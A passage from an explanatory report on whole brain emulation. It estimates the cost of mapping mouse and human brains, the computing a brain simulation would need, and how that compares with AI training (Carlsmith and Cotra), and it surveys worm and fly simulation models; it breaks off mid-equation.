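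Mapping a mouse brain's 70 million neurons for $100 million would require a cost of about $1.43 per neuron. At the trend's rate, reaching that cost from $100 per neuron would take a little over six more halvings, or about 32 years. The table extends the trend to other prices.

| Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain | Years from 2025, on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion | 0 |
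| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion | 18 |
| $1.43 | $100 million | $123 billion | 32 |
| $0.01 | $0.7 million | $860 million | 70 |

This trend line is based on very few data points. Zanichelli and colleagues had best estimates of the costs of worm, fly and zebrafish projects, plus experts' views of current costs. The zebrafish maps are unfinished, so their final cost may be higher.

The trend also doesn't account for differences in how hard neurons are to map, and mouse neurons are much larger than a fish larva's. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has about 4,400 synapses per neuron, eleven times as many as the female fly brain. Proofreading one pyramidal axon costs $400, four times as much as mapping a whole zebrafish neuron. Pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace, so the average over a mouse brain would be lower, but $100 per neuron is probably too low a starting point for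 a mouse today. Human neurons are even harder to map. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds only about 16,000 of them, so each takes up seven or eight times as much tissue as a neuron in the mouse sample.

A $100 million mouse map within a few years therefore depends on a sharp break from the trend. Some people in the field think the break has begun. Davi Bock, who leads a new federally funded imaging hub in Vermont, says in WAMC's *University of Vermont receives federal grant for advanced brain imaging research* (2026) that in the last five years or so, the imaging has become mature enough and AI has become capable of processing petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of images. This fits the burst of fly maps since 2024, though none of those maps shows what a mouse map would cost.

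### Automated tracing

Because proofreading takes up most of the budget, software that makes fewer mistakes could cut costs the most. Google researchers released one such system, PATHFINDER, in 2025. It first proposes many ways to join fragments of traced axon into whole neurons. A second model, which sees a larger region of tissue, then scores each proposal by how closely its shape resembles a real neuron's. This imitates human proofreaders, who are good at noticing when a whole cell looks wrong even though every local join looks fine.

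Its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput. Asimov Press gives the new rate as about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue per hour, which implies an earlier rate of about 800. If these are hours of a proofreader's time, as the comparison suggests, we could directly estimate the time needed to proofread a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^11 cubic microns.

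- At 800 cubic microns an hour, proofreading takes 625 million hours, or $6.3 billion at $10 an hour.
- At 67,200 cubic microns an hour, it takes 7.4 million hours, or $74 million.

PATHFINDER could make the largest item in the budget affordable for a $100 million project. That item would still take three-quarters of the money and require about 740 full-time proofreaders for five years. The result also comes from unusually high-quality images made by one method, and Zanichelli and colleagues call it a step change only if it holds up on other data.

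Proofreading also showed a smaller gain in a different set of mouse images, from the hippocampus, where it became about five times as efficient for one type of axon. The expert who reported that gain thinks a cortical axon that now costs $400 to correct might cost about $80 in a new dataset. The gap between a fivefold and an 84-fold gain gives a fair sense of how uncertain the near future of proofreading is.

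AI's help to brain mapping is already concrete. Whether brain maps will help AI in return is much less settled.

### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy might reduce the cost of imaging, which faster proofreading does not. The method replaces scarce electron microscopes with light microscopes that many laboratories already own. Technicians anchor the tissue's molecules to a gel that swells evenly when they add water, so the molecules keep their relative positions. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

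In 2025, researchers showed that a method called LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) can image expanded brain tissue well enough to trace every neuron in a block. They expanded pieces of mouse cortex about 16-fold and reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. They traced the neurons with software borrowed from electron microscopy, and people then proofread the results. The accuracy was comparable to that of the best electron microscope work. The researchers also labelled particular proteins in the same tissue to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find the direct electrical junctions between cells that electron microscopes usually miss.

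The block measured about 0.001 cubic millimetres and took 6.5 hours to image, so one such microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. That microscope was a standard model, and faster ones exist. ExA-SPIM collects 946 million voxels a second, 56 times LICONN's rate, and costs only $175,000 to $250,000. It has already imaged whole mouse brains in about a day per colour. But it resolves details only down to 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, which is far too coarse to trace every axon, and it was used to trace only a sparse set of labelled neurons.

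Nobody has imaged LICONN's tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed, but if someone could, a whole mouse brain would take about seven microscope-years per colour. Swelling the tissue 16-fold in every direction also multiplies its volume by about 4,100, so a mouse brain would fill about two litres of gel, which the laboratory would have to stain evenly and keep undistorted. With stronger expansion, a new lens for ExA-SPIM should resolve details 50 to 150 nanometres across, which is close to what mappers need but not yet enough.

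### Barcodes

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make tracing errors matter less. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins into brain cells. Each neuron makes its own random combination of these proteins. Technicians expand the tissue fivefold, stain for the proteins in several rounds and read each cell's combination as a barcode. If the software loses an axon at a damaged section, it can look for the same barcode on the other side.

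In about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, PRISM rejoined fragments across gaps of hundreds of microns, and automatic tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour. This comparison was with simpler light microscopy, so it does not show that tracing with PRISM is more accurate than the best software working on electron microscope images. Expanding the tissue fivefold gives an ordinary light microscope a resolution of only about 50 nanometres, the width of the thinnest axons.

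Eighteen proteins that are each either present or absent allow 2^18, or about 262,000, combinations. Many of a mouse's neurons would therefore share a barcode, and the software would have to use their positions and shapes to tell them apart. Using more proteins would reduce this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25, about 10 million of the 80 billion or so neurons in a human brain would have the same barcode as a neuron they synapse with. They consider this error rate low compared with those of current tracing.

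Delivery looks like the harder problem. Viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the method doesn't help with neurons that lack a barcode. The proteins also have to spread evenly throughout the cell, or the far end of an axon will show a different barcode from the cell body.

A research group at the University of Illinois goes further by mapping connections without tracing. In Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits*, Boxuan Zhao describes Connectome-seq, which gives each neuron an RNA barcode and uses special proteins to carry copies to its synapses. The researchers then isolate the synapses and sequence the RNA. Two neurons are connected if their barcodes appear at the same synapse. Sequencing is cheaper and faster than electron microscopy, and Zhao hopes to map a whole mouse brain. So far the group has mapped just over 1,000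 neurons in one circuit. The method lists connections but does not record the cells' shapes, which a detailed simulation would need.

### What a mouse would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published the most careful estimate of what it would take to map the wiring of a whole mouse brain. It estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes, and that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

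Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion", but also for proofreading making up more than 95% of the total cost. Only the higher range is consistent with that share. It is also consistent with the $6.3 billion calculated from the proofreading rate before PATHFINDER.

Schons writes in an Asimov Press essay that expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER together provide a path to a full map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is at least 70 times cheaper than Wellcome's estimate two years earlier. The 2025 emulation report, which Schons led, gives a more cautious estimate of $100 million to $1 billion for mouse programmes.

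Schons's figure depends on both imaging and proofreading becoming much cheaper. Wellcome's imaging budget alone was two to three times Schons's proposed total, and even that may have been too low. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of running an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Even at the lowest rate, a hundred microscope-years, or about 880,000 hours, would cost nearly $900 million, though a dedicated facility would presumably cost less per hour. After $74 million of proofreading, Schons's budget would leave $26 million for everything else. Electron microscopes can't do the imaging for that amount, so the plan depends on combining methods that have each worked only in small blocks of tissue.

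The projects under way are much smaller. A $33 million effort led from Harvard aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, about 2% of the brain. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.65 billion, but some of the Harvard money pays for developing methods, so a repeat should be cheaper. Changes in US government funding disrupted the project in early 2025, though the technical work appeared to continue. The Allen Institute leads a similar project to map up to 10 cubic millimetres over five years with two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes over the same period.

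By one calculation, twenty imaging systems, each averaging 200 million voxels a second, could scan a mouse brain in about four years. Some later accounts describe this scan as if it had happened, but nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain finely enough to map its synapses.

### Extending the estimates to a human brain

The human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, roughly 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. The next table gives the time one microscope would need to image each brain in a single colour. The last row combines two methods that nobody has yet used together.

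| Imaging method | Mouse, microscope-years | Human, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope, 100 to 200 million voxels per second | 80 to 160 | 190,000 to 380,000 |
| LICONN, as demonstrated | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN's tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 |

The Wellcome study's own estimate for electron microscopy falls inside the first range. The study estimates that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes, or 300,000 microscope-years. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion. The hypothetical combination in the last row would need 1,600 much cheaper microscopes over the same decade. But expansion would swell the brain to about five cubic metres of gel, and nobody has attempted it at anything near that scale.

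Storage is a large but more ordinary problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan of a human brain with 10-nanometre voxels, stored at two bytes per voxel, would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a million petabytes, and the world's total digital storage capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. One compression method has shrunk electron microscope images 128-fold without harming later tracing. That much compression would reduce the data to a size the largest data centres might handle.

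| Brain | Raw images at 10 nm | After 128-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | about 1 exabyte (1,000 petabytes) | 8 petabytes |
| Marmoset | 11.6 exabytes | 91 petabytes |
| Macaque | 208 exabytes | 1.6 exabytes |
| Human | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | 16 to 22 exabytes |

Proofreading would be a greater obstacle than storage. Reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human cortex sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER's best rate would reduce that to about 18 billion hours, or a year of work for nine million people. Mapping a human brain therefore requires almost fully automated tracing. Current AI progress makes that easier to imagine than it was in 2023, but the microscopes, staining and sectioning would still take years of physical work.

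Researchers have so far imaged about one cubic millimetre of human brain at this resolution, or about 0.00008% of the roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres in a whole brain. Published figures vary, partly because of rounding and partly because of error. Jain and Lichtman say one-millionth, or 0.0001%. Zanichelli and colleagues give both 0.00007% and 0.000001%, the second of which is about 80 times too small. These figures all describe the volume imaged, but the original release of that sample included only 104 proofread cells.

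An international collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain, using X-rays from about ten synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators that produce very bright beams. X-rays pass through slabs two to three millimetres thick, so the brain needs far fewer cuts, and the team has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a single beamline would finish in a little over two years. The target resolution of 300 nanometres would show where cells lie and long fibres run, but not the synapses that an emulation needs. Other X-ray researchers have resolved single synapses in small frozen samples, at speeds far too slow for a whole brain.

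## How much computing a brain takes: supercomputer simulations and theoretical estimates

Supercomputers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, provided the neurons are simple and the wiring is partly random. It is much less clear how much computing a faithful copy would take. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation has to include. Researchers still don't know, but they can work out how much computing particular levels of detail would take.

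### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. Its best-known model, published in 2015, covered a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. In 2013 the EU launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Neither project produced a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a whole brain.

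Schons, writing on the State of Brain Emulation website, credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but concedes that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. The journalist Tangermann is blunter, writing in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that efforts like the Human Brain Project "fell largely flat". According to the technology site Stuff, most observers now think the European project failed, and it has shifted to making software for studying brain data.

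The blunt versions seem fair as judgments of the attempt to simulate a brain, but a faster computer would not have made either project succeed. In 2005 no one had mapped the wiring of even an insect's brain, so a team with unlimited computing power would still have had to guess most of the wiring of a rodent's.

### Larger simulations since 2021

Later teams have run far larger networks, mostly by using simpler neurons.

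| Simulation | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Human brain | 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex | 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments, with ion channels | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | about 32 |
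| Macaque visual cortex | 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Simple point neurons | 32 GPUs | about 15 |
| Human brain (CerebroSim) | 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the cerebellum model and the 2024 model. A Japanese team built the cerebellum model from measured cell densities and layer thicknesses, then tested it on the reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The model's Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, fired 50 to 80 times a second. That is within the range of 20 to 100 found in animal studies, but the range is wide enough to be easy to match.

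Scans of living people determined how many neurons the 2024 model had in each three-millimetre cube of brain and how likely any two cubes were to be connected. The researchers then tuned the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signal resembled fMRI recordings. The correlation with the recordings reached 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. One second of brain activity took one to two minutes to simulate, depending on how often the neurons fired.

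The close match to fMRI is limited evidence that the model's individual cells are set correctly, because fMRI pools so many neurons that very different settings could produce the same signal. The team also trained the model to predict how people rate the emotional content of images, and its predictions correlated with their actual ratings at 0.655. A much smaller model fitted to the same scans might do as well.

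The 2025 mouse model has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the human models but simulates each in far more detail. Kuriyama and colleagues presented it at SC25, a supercomputing conference. It uses a "perisomatic" neuron model, which concentrates the ion channels around the cell body, according to their summary on the website of Neulite, the software they wrote for it. The model covers 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers built it with the Allen Institute. Each second of activity takes about 32 seconds to compute, according to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). In *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the Allen Institute suggests using the model to study how seizures spread and how brain waves shape attention.

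The macaque model shows how much of the mouse model's computing load comes from its detail. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) used 32 GPUs to simulate a macaque model with almost as many synapses as the mouse model, at about twice the speed. Researchers at the University of Sussex had already run a macaque model of the same size on a single desktop workstation, according to NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo 'Almost-Unlimited Size' Brain Simulations Using GPUs*.

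The largest human-scale simulation so far came in September 2026. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, the same number as in the 2024 model, and 100 trillion synapses, twice as many. They used LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that had ranked first on the TOP500 list that June (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026).

A comparable German simulation is still only planned. Tangermann writes that researchers at the Jülich Research Centre demonstrated a network as large as the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons, on the JUPITER supercomputer. But the largest network that Golosio and colleagues actually ran had about 230 million neurons and used 1,024 GPUs. For larger networks, they had a few processors build their share of the connections, measured the time and memory this took, and extrapolated, without simulating any activity in those networks.

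### Size and fidelity

CerebroSim shows how a large simulation can still be a poor likeness of a brain. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 voxels and used MRI to estimate how many neurons each voxel contains and how likely it is to connect to each of the others. A voxel holds about 870,000 neurons on average in the cortex and about 46 million elsewhere. They had no data on detail finer than a voxel, so the software connects the neurons at random, following a standard circuit, and draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve.

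If Feng and colleagues ran the software again with a different random seed, they would get a network with entirely different connections. They could not tell from their data which of the two was closer to a real brain.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that specifying a human brain's wiring requires 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, or about 2 petabytes. A table of connection probabilities between 19,968 voxels lacks nearly all of that information. It has about 400 million entries and, at 32 bits per entry, takes up 1.6 gigabytes, about a millionth as much.

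CerebroSim can run without storing its synapses. When a neuron fires, the software regenerates that neuron's connections from a random seed, then discards them. In a test covering 0.78% of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The Sussex researchers used a similar method to fit their macaque model on one workstation. The method works only because the connections in these models are generated at random. In a real brain, the connections hold much of what the animal has learned, so a simulator would have to store them.

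The model's synapses also never change, because Feng and colleagues left out plasticity. They say biologists know too little about it to set its parameters across a whole brain. The network therefore starts with no learned information and can't acquire any. It is much like a large language model with random numbers in place of its trained weights, which would have the right size and architecture but produce gibberish.

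Feng and colleagues did little to test their model against a real brain. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons under simulated normal and epileptic conditions and described the normal pattern as more stable. They also acknowledged that the output of such simulations does not match fMRI signals well.

Some scientists still expect to learn from scale alone. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, also quoted by Tangermann, replies that matching the brain's size doesn't make a network a simulation of the brain. Even if Diesmann is right about the physics of large networks, that may not bring anyone closer to AGI, because a developer gains nothing from a brain-sized network that performs no task.

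### The arithmetic of a human emulation

If the missing wiring data were available, the computing needed to run the model would depend mainly on how much detail it includes about each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two versions. The simple version uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses that produce a brief pulse of current after each spike. The more complex version divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the ion channels in each, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use.

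Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron for one millisecond takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations. A single compartment with ion channels takes a few hundred to well over a thousand. At 690 operations per compartment, a five-compartment neuron needs 3,450 operations per simulated millisecond, or 3.45 million FLOP/s.

Synapses are far cheaper individually but much more numerous. A conventional simulation updates each one every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. If each update takes eight operations, a synapse needs 80,000 FLOP/s. For a human brain, these figures give

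- neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Synapses account for 98% of the total, so it depends heavily on the number of synapses, which is poorly known. Estimates for the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which would put the total between 8 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

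Those figures are within reach of the largest AI clusters. Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, had 100,000 GPUs when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025, and in theory it could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s at the low precision common in AI. But even the more complex version leaves out hormone-like signals, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and long-term plasticity. Without long-term plasticity, the emulated person could form no new memories, and an emulation that can't learn would fall well short of AGI.

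The mouse cortex run suggests how quickly the computing required grows with extra detail. Feng and colleagues report that it sustained an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If it took 32 seconds to simulate one second, each of its 9 million neurons used about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per simulated second. Simulating 86 billion such neurons in real time would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, some 160 times the five-compartment estimate. This figure is rough because the speed and FLOP/s measurements may come from different runs, and better software could lower it. Modelling individual atoms would take so much more computing that Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic for even a single neuron over any useful length of time.

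### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Most updates in a conventional simulation are unnecessary. Human neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so a synapse updated 10,000 times a second receives a spike in very few of those steps. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how its state has changed since the last spike.

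At four spikes a second and a generous 100 operations per spike, simulating a synapse takes 400 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. Simulating all 170 trillion synapses would then take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The neurons would still take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, because their ion channels change continuously and the simulation has to keep updating them. The total is about 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a reduction of nearly 40-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a larger reduction, of several orders of magnitude, but on the figures used here it could not exceed 47-fold even if the synapses required no computation.

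Some chips are event-driven by design. The largest such system Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, or just over 1% of a human brain's neurons and less than 0.1% of its synapses. On ordinary GPUs, event-driven software is still uncommon, and its advantage shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

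### Memory and communication

Event-driven updating reduces arithmetic but not storage, because the computer has to store silent synapses as well as active ones. If each synapse needs four 32-bit numbers for its state and target, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. LineShine has about 1.5 petabytes of fast memory next to its processors and about 11.6 petabytes of slower memory, so the synapses would fit on the machine, but not all in fast memory.

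Moving the numbers to the processors is even harder. A conventional simulation would have to read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second, or 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. Even if everything were in fast memory, LineShine could read only about 1.8 × 10^17 bytes per second, so the simulation would run 150 times slower than real time. The machine's theoretical peak arithmetic speed, 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is only five times too low.

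An event-driven simulation needs less than 1% of that memory traffic, but the traffic is hard to handle efficiently. Each neuron's targets are scattered across the machine, so each spike sets off many small reads and messages, with very little arithmetic for each. In CerebroSim, the average message held 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were heading the same way and used the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send it while the processors did other work. This raised performance by 59% to 262%, depending on the test.

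Even so, CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s that its computer reaches on the standard benchmark. At the same efficiency, a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster would sustain 10^18 FLOP/s. That would be enough for the event-driven emulation, but the conventional one would need 14 times as much.

Faster processors alone will not overcome the limits that memory and links between chips place on brain simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processor speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. The El Capitan supercomputer has about 42,000 times the processing power that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Large AI models run into the same limits, so chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to work on reducing them, and brain modellers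 will benefit without paying for the work.

A summary from State of Brain Emulation (2025) identifies more and better experimental data as the main need for emulation. Processors and memory are smaller constraints for now.

### Carlsmith's estimate

An AI system could match a person's abilities without simulating neurons, and might need far less computing than a brain simulation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He thought it less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

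Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. His mechanistic method estimates how much computing it would take to capture what each part of the brain contributes to the task. For example, 170 trillion synapses that each receive one spike a second, at one to ten operations per spike, need 1.7 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Eighty-six billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons add 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The total is about 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's central figure.

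This calculation explains most of the gap between 10^15 and the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s of the five-compartment emulation. It counts operations per spike instead of per time step, and it assumes that a very simple neuron model captures everything that matters. If the slow chemistry inside neurons or their branching inputs do important computing, the estimate is too low.

The functional method avoids that assumption. Researchers choose a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the early stages of vision, measure how much computing the machines use, and scale up to the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the chosen part. It also assumes that the machines do the same job as that part, but a program that labels photographs does only some of what a visual cortex does.

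Landauer's principle provides an upper limit. It sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can perform in a second. Neurons almost certainly use far more than the minimum energy, so the real figure should be much lower. This is the main reason for doubting estimates above 10^21 operations a second, though it does not show that a computer could do the same job as efficiently.

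The communication method compares the brain's internal traffic with a computer's. Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) cites an estimate by the research group AI Impacts that the brain carries between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals a second. The best supercomputer of 2021 reached 10^14 on the same measure. Byrnes thinks this comparison overstates how hard the brain is to match, because most of the brain's connections are short. If each chip simulated one compact block of tissue, perhaps a thousandth of the signals would have to pass between chips.

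None of the four methods is precise, and Carlsmith called the science "very far from settled". Still, 10^15 FLOP/s was not expensive even in 2020. Carlsmith noted that a GPU costing about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them, costing about $100,000, would be enough. He also warned that having the hardware would not bring human-level AI soon, because creating and training such a system would still be a substantial challenge.

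### The lifetime anchor

Training is where Carlsmith's figure entered AI forecasting. Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her methods, the lifetime anchor, asks how much computing a brain does while it grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

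According to Byrnes, Cotra estimated that this much computing would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She then assumed that an artificial system would learn less efficiently than a brain, by a factor centred on 1,000, which raised the middle of her range to 10^27 FLOP. She gave the whole method a weight of 5% in her forecast.

One of Cotra's reasons was that the lifetime anchor seemed to imply that someone should already have been close to building transformative AI. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, and several companies could have afforded ten or a hundred times more. Cotra also pointed out that many AI models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

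Byrnes answers both objections by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the brain runs a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's deep learning and that nobody has yet worked out. If so, no company could have used it in 2019, however rich, and its data needs can't be inferred from those of existing models.

Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 should be well below one. Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate for a computer doing the brain's work, so adding a penalty for being artificial counts the same inefficiency twice. A programmer who understood the algorithm also would not need to imitate neurons. For example, simulating a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm takes many operations, but a programmer can get the same rhythm from one line of code containing a sine function.

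If his assumption holds, Byrnes considers it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that training would cost less than $10 million. He thinks engineers might need less than ten years to turn the new algorithm into industrial systems, since deep learning took about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough to models with over a billion parameters.

### The anchor compared with current training runs

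Leading AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use in training, but the size of their clusters gives a good idea. Colossus, with 100,000 GPUs, had a theoretical peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s. If training runs at 40% of that peak, the cluster performs 10^24 operations, one lifetime by Carlsmith's figure, in about seven hours. A 100-day run would reach 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 350 lifetimes. The next table shows how long the same cluster would need under other assumptions.

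| Basis | Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP for 30 years | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 10^24 | 7 hours |
| The same, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^27 | 290 days |
| Five-compartment emulation, conventional updating | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 11 years |
| Level that Carlsmith thought less than 10% likely to be too low | 10^21 | 10^30 | 790 years |

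The simplest version of the anchor has failed as a forecast, because developers passed 10^24 FLOP in the early 2020s and the first models trained with that much computing were not AGI. This supports Cotra's view that deep learning needs much more computing than a brain does to reach a given level of ability. Her adjusted figure of 10^27 is now also within reach, since xAI planned to double the cluster, which would cut the time needed to about five months. An anchor based on 10^15 FLOP/s therefore no longer gives a future date. If AGI arrives in the next few years, this version of the method will look roughly right, but so will many other forecasts.

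Byrnes's argument still holds, because it concerns an algorithm that nobody has tried. It gives reason to think that a shortage of computing would not hold developers back for long if neuroscientists discovered how the brain learns and the method worked on ordinary chips. A single large company could then run hundreds of training attempts, each at the scale of a human lifetime, within a few months. A discovery about learning could therefore matter much more for AGI than a larger simulation.

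The calculation leaves out evolution, which has shaped the wiring and drives of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. A developer who had only the learning algorithm would also need to supply that starting point, by copying it from brain maps, designing it or searching for it with more computing. Thirty years of brain activity would then understate the resources needed, possibly by a lot.

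An emulation of an adult brain would need no training, because the scan would capture what the person had already learned. This requires a scan that records the strengths of the synapses as well as their locations. By contrast, raising a five-compartment emulation from birth would occupy the cluster for 11 years at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

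## Simulations built from wiring and physiology, tested against animals

CerebroSim's connections are random, so almost nothing in it can be compared with any particular brain. Other teams have built much smaller models from measured wiring or detailed physiology and checked them against living animals. The best of these predict which neurons set off a simple reflex, and one learned a task at about the same pace as monkeys, but none comes close to doing everything its animal can do.

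### The roundworm

The worm ought to be the easiest animal to simulate, since it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an international open-science collaboration. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described a modular simulation engine, designed so that contributors could improve one part without rebuilding the rest. A 2018 paper, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes two of the main modules: c302, which builds networks of model neurons, and Sibernetic, which simulates the worm's soft body in a fluid or gel. The collaborators hoped that biologists would experiment on the finished simulation, for example by deleting any synapse and watching what changed.

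OpenWorm has produced useful software but not a complete virtual worm. Its modellers still have to guess most of what the wiring map leaves out, including the neuropeptide signals that bypass the worm's synapses.

Some worm models do crawl. In *Dynamic Worm*, Kim and Shlizerman (2018) fed simulated current into chosen neurons and used the model's output to bend a simulated body. Only precise combinations of neurons produced coherent crawling or turning. Kim and Shlizerman searched for these combinations, so their result shows that this wiring can produce crawling, but not that a worm's own senses would trigger it.

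BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, goes further by letting the simulated worm sense its surroundings. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail, including their shapes, and its makers used recordings of real worms to set the network's activity. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, recommends this combination of brain, body and environment as a pattern for small, robust AI systems, such as those that steer robots. But finding food is only one behaviour, and a model with fewer than half of the worm's neurons can't show how the whole nervous system works. Nearly forty years after the worm's wiring was mapped, Zanichelli and colleagues credit the current models only with reproducing "specific behaviors".

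### A fly brain with one adjustable number

A very simple model of the fly's brain has probably passed harder tests than any worm model, although the fly has more than 400 times as many neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, treated 127,400 neurons from the female fly map as identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each one has a voltage v and an input g, which follow two equations:

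dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ.

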